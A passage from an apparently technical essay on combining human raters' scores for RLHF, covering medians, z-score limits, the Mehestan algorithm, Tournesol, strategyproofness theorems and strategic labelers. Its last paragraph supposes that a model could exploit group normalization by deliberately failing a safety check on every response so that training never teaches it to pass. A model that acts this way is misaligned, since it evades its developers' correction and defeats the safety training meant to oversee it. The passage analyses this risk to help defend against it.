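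Raters in RLHF usually can't add options, because the policy writes the responses. On a site where people choose what to rate, they can.

### What a 7 has to mean

The median of raw scores does well in that table, but it relies on an assumption that normalization avoids. Suppose three raters score responses P and Q as follows.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Rater 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Rater 3 | 2 | 3 |
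| Median | 5 | 3 |

P wins. Suppose rater 3 has the same opinions but is more generous, and gives 7 and 8. The medians become 7 and 8, and Q wins. So the winner depends on how generously rater 3 scores, which has nothing to do with either response.

Balinski and Laraki, who favour rules of this kind, accept the assumption openly. They think of a grade as a message in a common language, not as a measure of enjoyment, so a judge can dislike a wine and still grade it "excellent". They say that a consistent collective decision is impossible without a common language.

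Trained translators marking errors against written guidelines may come close to having such a language, but chatbot users giving scores out of 100 probably don't. A developer can standardize each rater's scores before taking the median. This removes the effect of rater 3's generosity, but it makes the result depend on which options each rater scored.

### A cap on z-scores

However extreme a rater's raw scores are, there is a limit to how large a z-score can get. Suppose a rater scores n items. The z-scores add up to 0 and their squares add up to n. If one item has a z-score of t, the others must add up to −t. Their squares have the smallest possible total when they are all equal to −t/(n − 1), and that total is t²/(n − 1). So

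t² + t²/(n − 1) ≤ n

which simplifies to t² ≤ n − 1, or

t ≤ √(n − 1)

The same limit applies to negative z-scores. With three responses, the limit is 1.41, which is what A gets from a report of 7, 0 and 0.

| Scores standardized together | Largest possible z-score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 2.65 |
| 64 | 7.94 |
| 512 | 22.6 |

In a GRPO group of eight responses, no advantage can exceed 2.65, even if a faulty reward model gives one response a score of a million. The limit is much higher for large pools: if a trainer standardized the scores of 64 such groups together, an advantage could reach 22.6. Similarly, a rater who scores more items can give a favourite a larger z-score.

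Reaching the cap has a drawback for the rater. Suppose someone scores five items 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, then changes the 5 to 1,000.

| Raw score | Z-score before | Z-score after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.41 | −0.504 |
| 2 | −0.71 | −0.501 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.499 |
| 4 | 0.71 | −0.496 |
| 5, then 1,000 | 1.41 | 2.00 |

The favourite gains 0.59, but the rater now has almost no influence on how the other four items compare. A liar who cares about only one item benefits from this trade, but an honest rater who happens to score one extraordinary item loses from it.

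Range normalization squeezes scores in the same way. When Allouah and colleagues drew items' true quality from a distribution with many extreme values, the median of range-normalized scores recovered the true scores very poorly. They suggest that the outliers pushed all the other scores together.

### Limiting what one rater can do

Capping each score doesn't help much if only one or two people score an item, so Allouah and colleagues define a stronger property. A rule is *L-Lipschitz resilient* if removing any one rater, whatever that rater reported, changes each item's final score by at most L. F dishonest raters can therefore move a score by at most F × L from what it would be without them.

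The mean of raw scores doesn't have this property for any L, because one rater can move it anywhere by reporting a large enough number. The median doesn't have it either, because if only one person has scored an item, that person's score is the median. Even with many raters, one more can sometimes move the median a lot. Suppose 500 people give an item 0, another 500 give it 10, and ties break towards zero. The median is 0, but one more score of 10 moves it to 10.

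If all scores lie between 0 and 1, any average or median of them is technically resilient with L equal to 1. But an L of 1 allows one rater to move an item across the whole scale, so resilience is useful only when L is small.

Allouah and colleagues achieve this with a *quadratically regularized median*. For scores x₁, x₂ and so on, it is the number z that minimizes

z² / (2L) + Σ |z − xᵢ|

The sum alone would give the ordinary median. The first term pulls the result towards zero. Each rater pulls z towards their own score with a force of 1, however far away that score is, and the first term pulls back with a force of z/L. The forces balance when

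z = L × (number of scores above z − number of scores below z)

unless z reaches someone's score first and stops there. Adding or removing a rater changes the total force by at most 1, so z moves by at most L.

With L at 0.1, a single rater who gives an item 1,000 moves the item's score from 0 to 0.1. In the example with two camps of 500, the extra rater also moves the score from 0 to 0.1, not to 10. As L grows, the result approaches the ordinary median.

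The pull towards zero makes the choice of zero important. Applied to the five raters' scores with L at 0.1, the rule gives:

| Scores | A, honest | B, honest | A, after the lie | B, after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Z-scores | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |

Five raters can move a score at most 0.5 away from zero. On the raw scale, A and B are both beyond that limit, at 6 and 7, so they tie when everyone is honest, and the lie makes A win. On the standardized scale, zero is each rater's own average, and B wins with or without the lie. The lie still lowers B's score by 0.4, or 0.2 per liar, which is twice L because changing a report is equivalent to removing one rater and adding another.

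### Protecting the common scale as well

Raters who score different items can't be put on a common scale one at a time. Using other people's scores to set a rater's scale solves that problem but creates another way to cheat. If Alice prefers one item to another, a dishonest rater could try to shrink Alice's scale until the difference between her scores almost disappears.

Mehestan, the algorithm that Allouah and colleagues propose, limits this kind of influence too. It has four steps:

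1. Rescale each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. For every pair of raters who scored the same two items differently, compare the sizes of their gaps. Combine these comparisons to decide how much to stretch each rater's scale.
3. Compare the raters' stretched scores on shared items in the same way, to decide how far to shift each scale.
4. Take the regularized median of the adjusted scores for each item.

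Steps 2 and 3 need a rule that gives the exact mean when everyone agrees, since otherwise the scales won't match. They also need to limit each rater's influence. Allouah and colleagues use a clipped mean, which replaces any value outside a certain interval with the nearest end of the interval and then averages. For N values, the interval is

regularized median ± L × N / 4

where the regularized median uses L/4 in place of L. The interval widens as more raters take part, so with enough of them it contains every value and the result is the ordinary mean. If all the values lie between −1 and 1 and L is 0.1, 80 raters are enough.

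Removing one rater moves the centre of the interval by at most L/4 and each end by at most L/4 relative to the centre. Losing that rater's clipped value moves the average by at most L/2. In total, the clipped mean moves by at most L.

The clipped mean is less suitable for the final step. With L at 1, it gives A 0.50 and B 0.45 when applied to the five raters' z-scores after the lie, so A wins. The regularized median with the same L gives A 0 and B 1, so B wins.

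Mehestan runs each step with L/7 so that one rater's effects on the stretch, the shift and the final score add up to at most L.

### How well Mehestan worked

Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on 150 simulated raters and 300 items. The honest raters all had the same underlying preferences, but each stretched and shifted the scores differently. Half of them never scored the best fifth of the items, and the other half never scored the worst fifth. The dishonest raters scored every item and all submitted the same set of random scores, while honest raters scored only about 8% of the items. Dishonest raters therefore outnumbered honest ones on a typical item once they made up more than about 7% of all raters.

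Accuracy here is the correlation between the final scores and the true ones, averaged over 20 runs. The median of raw scores failed to recover the true scores with or without dishonest raters. Without dishonest raters, Mehestan was only slightly less accurate with L limited to 0.1 than with no limit. With dishonest raters, the unlimited version did poorly and the limited version was more accurate, which suggests that the limit provides most of the protection, not the common scale.

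Random scores are a weak attack, though. A dishonest rater who knew the algorithm could choose items that few others had scored, or try to distort particular people's scales. The guarantee limits the damage from such attacks too, but the experiment doesn't show how much they would do within that limit.

Recovering the true scores also requires a lot of overlap and many raters. Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan recovers unanimous preferences if every pair of raters has at least two items in common to which each rater gave different scores, and if each item has at least

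(8 / L) × (largest true gap / smallest true gap)²

raters. In the earlier example with four items whose true scores were −2, −1, 1 and 2, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1. With L at 0.1, that means 1,280 raters for each item. Fewer may be enough in practice, but halving L doubles the number in the formula.

### A version with thousands of users

*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes an adaptation of Mehestan that Tournesol, a website where people compare YouTube videos, has used since September 2023. More than 10,000 users have made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos, so each video has appeared in about 11 comparisons on average, far below 1,280.

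With so little overlap, the developers had to simplify. They skip the first step because users' comparisons already have a fixed scale from −10 to 10. They also compare each user's scale only with those of the 100 most active users who have enough trust.

The adjusted scores had many extreme values, some more than 30 standard deviations from the mean. The formula above allows this only in a pool of more than 900 scores. To keep the extreme scores from inflating the divisor, the developers base it on where 90% of the scores lie.

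The final step uses an L of 0.1. Tournesol displays scores between −100 and 100, and one user with full voting rights can move a video's score by at most about 10 points in that step.

A limit on each account does not stop someone from gaining influence by opening a thousand accounts. Tournesol therefore gives more weight to people with email addresses from domains that make fake accounts difficult, and to people they vouch for. One user's vouches can add at most four times that user's own trust to the total. Similarly, if a developer includes five near-copies of an accuracy reward, a limit on each reward still allows accuracy five times the influence of a single reward.

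Hoang and colleagues also ran simulations in which hostile users scored everything the opposite way from honest ones. When most users were trustworthy, a larger L made the final scores more accurate. If L was too small in the steps that set the scales, the algorithm barely adjusted them, and the results were worse when users mostly rated videos they liked.

In its last step, Tournesol aims for a score that only about 20% of users fall below, rather than the median. This favours videos that nearly everyone considers good over those that half the users love and half hate. It also lets a fifth of the users sink a video, where the median would require half, but raising one takes about four-fifths. Among the five raters, the two liars make up 40%, so they can pull B down to 0 while A stays at 6. Making videos easier to sink than to raise may be sensible for a site worried about promoting harmful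 ones.

### When the extreme scores are sincere

The two raters who reported 7, 0 and 0 were lying. But suppose two other people report the same scores honestly, because response B recommends a drug that is dangerous with a medicine they take. A then has the higher average utility, 6.4 to B's 4.2, but the median still chooses B. Any rule that uses only the reported scores must give the same answer in both cases, so it can't ignore the dishonest scores without also ignoring the honest ones.

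Francis Galton made the best-known argument for ignoring extremes. Karl Pearson's biography of him, in the chapter *Statistical Investigations*, quotes his complaint that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". Galton also observed that a majority would call any figure other than the median too high or too low. He was thinking of juries setting damages and committees deciding on a grant, where an extreme figure may well be a mistake. The argument is much weaker when people report how a decision will affect them, because someone with a great deal to lose can give an extreme report that is accurate.

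In the earlier student-aid example, most students lose slightly from hearing about the grant, so the answer that omits it wins under both the median and the Borda count. The Borda count averages percentile ranks, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this compresses strong preferences if each person's utilities roughly follow a bell curve. An option two standard deviations above the person's average is at about the 98th percentile, so an option four standard deviations above can rank only about 2 percentile points higher.

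A developer can let extreme scores count in only one direction, as Tournesol does. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried something similar with a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each response. Half of its training comparisons were about helpfulness and half were about avoiding harm, but the data didn't show which was which. They ranked responses by the 1st percentile of the predicted scores, so a response had to do acceptably on both to rank well.

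They tested this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and measured how often the model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one score per response | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Bell-curve prediction, average score | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| Bell-curve prediction, 1st percentile | 20.3 | 66.4 |
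| Prediction over fixed score levels, average score | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Prediction over fixed score levels, 1st percentile | 13.4 | 66.2 |

Giving strong objections more influence was an improvement here because they were mostly about real harm. If raters exaggerated, the same rule would let a few of them veto any response they disliked.

A moral theory's scores can be as extreme as a dishonest rater's. The firefighting robot described earlier had 1% credence in a theory with enormous scores, and taking a median weighted by credence stops that theory from controlling the robot. With only two theories, however, the weighted median always follows the more probable one. Someone with 51% credence in utilitarianism would then act as if certain of it, no matter how much was at stake according to the other theory.

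## Can any scheme remove the incentive to misreport?

A rule is *strategyproof* if no scorer can gain by misreporting, whatever the other scorers report. When there are three or more options and preferences can take any form, essentially the only strategyproof rule is to pick one scorer at random and adopt that scorer's favourite option. Other rules are strategyproof only if preferences or the available policies have a special structure.

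### Drawing a ballot from a hat

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the basic theorem in the 1970s. It concerns rules that pick one winner from everyone's rankings of the options without using chance. Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) states that any such rule is open to manipulation, guarantees one person their favourite among the possible outcomes, or never produces more than two outcomes. A majority vote between two options is safe from manipulation because nobody gains by voting for the one they like less.

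A language model's policy is a lottery over responses, so rules that use chance are more relevant here. Gibbard describes a strategyproof rule that draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice. Another draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. He proves that every strategyproof rule based on rankings is a random mixture of rules, each of which either can be influenced by only one voter or can choose only between two fixed options. If the rule must also never choose an option that everyone ranks below some other option, it must be a *random dictatorship*, which picks a voter with fixed probabilities and adopts that voter's favourite.

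Scores contain more information than rankings, but Aanund Hylland showed in 1980 that using them doesn't help prevent misreporting. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, give a simpler proof of his unpublished theorem, in which every voter's utilities run from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best. With at least three options, a rule that uses these scores and chooses an option whenever everyone likes it best is strategyproof only if it is a random dictatorship. The theorem therefore applies to range-normalized scores, and also to z-scores computed over the same options, because the 0-to-1 scores determine them.

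Random dictatorship can be very wasteful. In an example from Dutta and colleagues, 1,000 voters each have a different favourite but share the same second choice, which random dictatorship never picks. If each voter values their favourite at 1, the second choice at 0.99 and other people's favourites at 0, picking the second choice would produce a total utility of 990, while drawing a ballot produces 1. Strategyproofness only rules out gains from lying alone, and all 1,000 voters would be better off if they agreed to lie and list the second choice first.

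Random dictatorship also runs into trouble when voters can be indifferent between options, because the voter whose ballot is drawn may have several favourites. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no extension of random dictatorship to such cases is both efficient and strategyproof.

### Why rescaling the scores does not help

Range normalization fixes a rater's highest and lowest scores, but the rater can still misreport the ones in between. Suppose Alice ranks three responses P, Q and R, in that order. The other raters' normalized scores add up to 2.0 for P, 2.5 for Q and 1.0 for R. Alice's honest scores are 1, 0.6 and 0, so Q beats P by 3.1 to 3.0. If she lowers her score for Q to 0.4, P beats Q by 3.0 to 2.9.

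Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016) explain in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* why every deterministic rule that uses more than rankings can reward misreporting. Suppose Alice prefers P to Q, and two sets of scores give the same ranking, but one makes P win and the other makes Q win. Alice will submit the first set whether or not it is accurate. A strategyproof deterministic rule can therefore use only the rankings, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies.

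Rules with chance can use some information about strength of preference. In one example from Ehlers and colleagues, the rule has two lotteries to choose from:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Second lottery | 0% | 75% | 25% |

The rule uses the first lottery if Alice's gap between P and Q is larger than her gap between Q and R, and the second if it is smaller. These are the choices she would make herself, so she has no reason to lie. But nothing she reports can make P certain, so the rule would not choose P with certainty even if everyone liked it best. Hylland's theorem shows that random dictatorship is the only kind of rule that gives no one a reason to lie and always chooses an option everyone likes best.

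Ehlers and colleagues also prove that a strategyproof rule must ignore strength of preference completely if small changes in raw scores always have small effects, judged by the same standard across the whole scale. This result matters less for normalized scores, because normalization alone can break that condition by turning a tiny raw difference into a large one. They also consider a weaker requirement than strategyproofness, that honesty be each person's best policy on average, given what they expect from the others. Some rules that use strength of preference meet this requirement, but under mild conditions, adding up utilities does not, and neither does any weighted sum that gives weight to more than one person.

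Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, offers a partial solution, which is to require that honesty be the best strategy only for voters with certain utility functions. For example, a rule could adopt an option outright if no more than one voter ranks something else first, and otherwise adopt the first choice on a randomly drawn ballot. Suppose eight of ten voters rank A first, Bob ranks B first, A second and C last, and the tenth voter ranks C first. If Bob is honest, A has an 80% chance of winning and B and C have 10% each. If he ranks A first instead, A wins for certain. Lying therefore removes both the 10% chance of B and the 10% chance of C, so honesty is best for Bob if he prefers B to A at least as strongly as he prefers A to C.

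The more dissenters the rule overrides, the more strongly voters have to prefer their favourite. Lederer proves that if voters are almost indifferent between their top two options, no efficient strategyproof rule can be much more decisive than drawing a ballot at random. This requirement for a strong preference suits language models poorly, because they often produce several versions of the same answer, so a rater's two favourites may barely differ.

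### Medians and majority judgement

The best-known exception, due to the economist Hervé Moulin, applies when the options lie on a line and preferences are *single-peaked*. This means that each person has an ideal point and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. Suppose five raters want answers of 100, 200, 300, 500 and 900 words. If the developer uses the median, 300, the rater who wants 500 can't raise it, because any report above 300 leaves it unchanged and any report below 300 would lower it. If the developer used the mean, 400, this rater could report 1,000 and get 500.

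According to Ehlers and colleagues, Moulin showed that a strategyproof rule for single-peaked preferences can use only people's ideal points, so it has to ignore how strongly they feel.

Balinski and Laraki's *majority judgement* uses medians to choose between options, even when the options don't lie on a line. Raters grade every option, and the one with the highest median grade wins. If a rater only wants each option's final grade to be as close as possible to the grade they think it deserves, they do best by grading honestly, for the same reason as with answer length. But a rater who cares which option wins can sometimes gain by exaggerating.

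| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 8 | 9 |
| Second rater | 9 | 6 |
| Third rater | 5 | 7 |
| Median | 8 | 7 |

Alice prefers B, but A wins. If she grades A at 0, A's median falls to 5 and B wins. Raising her grade for B would not help, because her grade is already above B's median.

This limit applies whenever A's median is higher than B's and a rater who prefers B wants to reverse the result. The rater can lower A's median only if they graded A at or above it, and can raise B's median only if they graded B at or below it. If both were true, they would have graded A above B. So a rater who honestly prefers B can use at most one of the two tactics, whereas both would work with an average.

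### One strategic labeler among many

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to raters, called labelers in the paper. Each of k labelers compares n fixed pairs of responses. A labeler's reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the response, and honest choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. A strategic labeler answers as if their weights were different, to get a final policy that scores higher under their true weights. The developer wants to maximize the labelers' average reward.

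In their simplest example, with names added for the features, Alice cares only about detail and Bob only about warmth.

| | Detail | Warmth | True total for Alice and Bob | Total after Alice lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Response B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If both labelers answer honestly, A wins. But Alice would get 0.75 from B and only 0.5 from A, so she answers as if she disliked warmth as much as she likes detail, and B wins. B still wins, by 0.53 to 0.50, even if the developer normalizes both labelers' weights to the same length.

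A single lie can do much more damage. Kleine Buening and colleagues study Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that adds up cautious estimates of the labelers' rewards. In their example, all labelers but one care mildly about the same feature. The last claims to care enormously about a feature that nobody values but that their preferred response has. This lie reduces total welfare from almost its maximum to almost zero. Rescaling everyone's weights to the same length would stop it if there are at least three labelers, because the lie depends on claiming a much stronger preference than anyone else's. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that labelers can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to do as well as possible for the worst-off labeler.

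They then prove that no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, so with 100 labelers the guarantee is at most 1%. In the hard cases, as in the example with 1,000 voters, each labeler has a different favourite and all share a second choice that is nearly as good. This is a worst case, and if labelers mostly agree, a random labeler's favourite may be close to the best response.

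To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and propose an algorithm called *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that best fits a labeler's choices.) The algorithm estimates each labeler's weights along with a margin of error, then takes the median weight for each feature. It picks the policy that would do best if the estimates were wrong in the least favourable way. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantees are

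gain from lying ≤ κ √(d/n)
loss of average welfare ≤ √(d/k) + c k √(d/n)

Here κ is smaller when the labeler's comparisons are informative about all the policies the model might end up with, and c is smaller when the comparisons are informative about the best policy. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per labeler would halve the bound on the gain from lying. Adding labelers reduces the first part of the welfare loss but increases the second, unless each labeler also makes many more comparisons.

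These guarantees assume that the available policies can vary the average amount of each feature independently. The best policy then maximizes every feature with a positive weight and minimizes every feature with a negative one. Only the signs of the median weights matter, so each feature is in effect decided by a majority vote between two outcomes, and raters gain nothing by lying. The features of real responses seldom vary independently, because adding detail usually adds length. They don't in Alice and Bob's example either, where more detail means less warmth.

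Another problem with the welfare guarantee is that its proof assumes the median weight approaches the average weight as the number of labelers grows. This is true if preferences are spread symmetrically, but not in general. In the earlier student-aid example, the average gain is positive but the median is negative, so the algorithm would leave the grant out even with unlimited data.

### A separate vote on every question

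In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show that more rules are strategyproof if the model chooses randomly between two possible answers, with probabilities that depend on the reward gap, rather than always choosing the one with the higher reward. Preferences are again weighted sums of features. A developer can then settle each question by a separate vote, as long as extra support for an answer never makes that answer less likely. Random dictatorship is one such rule.

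Ordinary pooled RLHF also becomes strategyproof in this model if labelers always choose the answer they prefer and the training questions are representative of those in deployment. Everyone's welfare is then the same as if each question were answered by following a randomly chosen labeler. If Alice prefers P to Q, voting for Q would only make her worse off.

Siththaranjan and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They show that pooled training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule under which people can gain by misreporting. The two results differ in what happens after the reward model is fitted. If the developer looks for the response with the highest reward, a rater can help a favourite by voting against its closest rival. The model of Wojtowicz and colleagues has no single winner for raters to compete over. Real training lies between these cases, because a KL penalty preserves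 some randomness but strong optimization concentrates on the highest-scoring responses.

The incentive to misreport also returns when honest labelers choose inconsistently. If Alice prefers P only slightly and picks it 60% of the time, she can gain by picking it every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore get exact strategyproofness only in the limit where labelers choose without error.

They also prove that random dictatorship can fall short of the best possible welfare by an arbitrarily large factor when a few people feel strongly and most people mildly prefer the opposite. The loss was limited in four datasets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. But they estimated how much people cared from how consistently those people chose, so they might have missed a minority with much more at stake.

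### Payments, and what raters actually do

The theorems so far assume no payments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two ways to use them. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) schemes charge participants for the loss their reports impose on others, so exaggerating can cost them money. Peer-prediction schemes pay raters according to how their answers relate to other raters' answers, which can reward honesty even when nobody can check what is true. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical. VCG also measures everyone's preferences in money, which favours people who can easily afford to pay. Peer prediction will not deter a rater who cares more about changing the model than about the payment.

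There is little direct evidence that raters misreport on purpose. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that an incentive exists, and Kleine Buening and colleagues work out its consequences, but neither paper documents a case of it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) provides the nearest evidence, reporting that showing people a single video of what an AI agent could do significantly changed their preferences about its behaviour. Labels therefore depend on what raters expect of the agent, which is different from lying to influence it. The paper suggests updating labelers' beliefs as training proceeds, and notes that this may also show them how their choices affect the agent. That could help honest raters give more useful answers, but it would also teach raters who want to manipulate the agent which answers achieve that.

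Most paid raters probably have little reason to misreport, since each is one of many and may never use the model. A political group, or a company whose products the model might recommend, has more to gain and can recruit other raters to help.

### Which scorers can plan a lie

A person who divides their credence between utilitarianism and Kantianism doesn't need a strategyproof rule, because the scores each theory gives don't depend on how the person combines them. Misreporting becomes possible when a system gives each theory its own trained agent, as Nash voting does, because those agents can learn to vote tactically.

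The people who write a fixed reward function can plan around normalization, even though the function itself can't. Suppose a team knows that the trainer will standardize its reward, and four responses score 0, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. After standardization, the best two are 0.25 apart. If the team mostly cares about separating those two, it can give the best response 1 and the rest 0, which widens the gap to 2.31. Developers who tune several rewards in this way are much like raters who exaggerate, even if they only want their own part of the system to work well.

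The policy can also affect the normalization, because the mean and standard deviation come from the scores of its own responses. Ordinary GRPO does not directly reward it for doing so, because the advantages in each group add up to zero whatever the spread, and the update treats the mean and standard deviation as constants. But a model that could predict how training would use its responses might exploit the normalization deliberately. If every response in a group fails a safety check, the scores for that check are identical and contribute nothing to the update. The model could therefore avoid being trained to pass the check by failing it every time. Changing the divisor would not fix this, because every score equals the group's mean. The developer would need to notice the uniform failures and add a passing response from another source.
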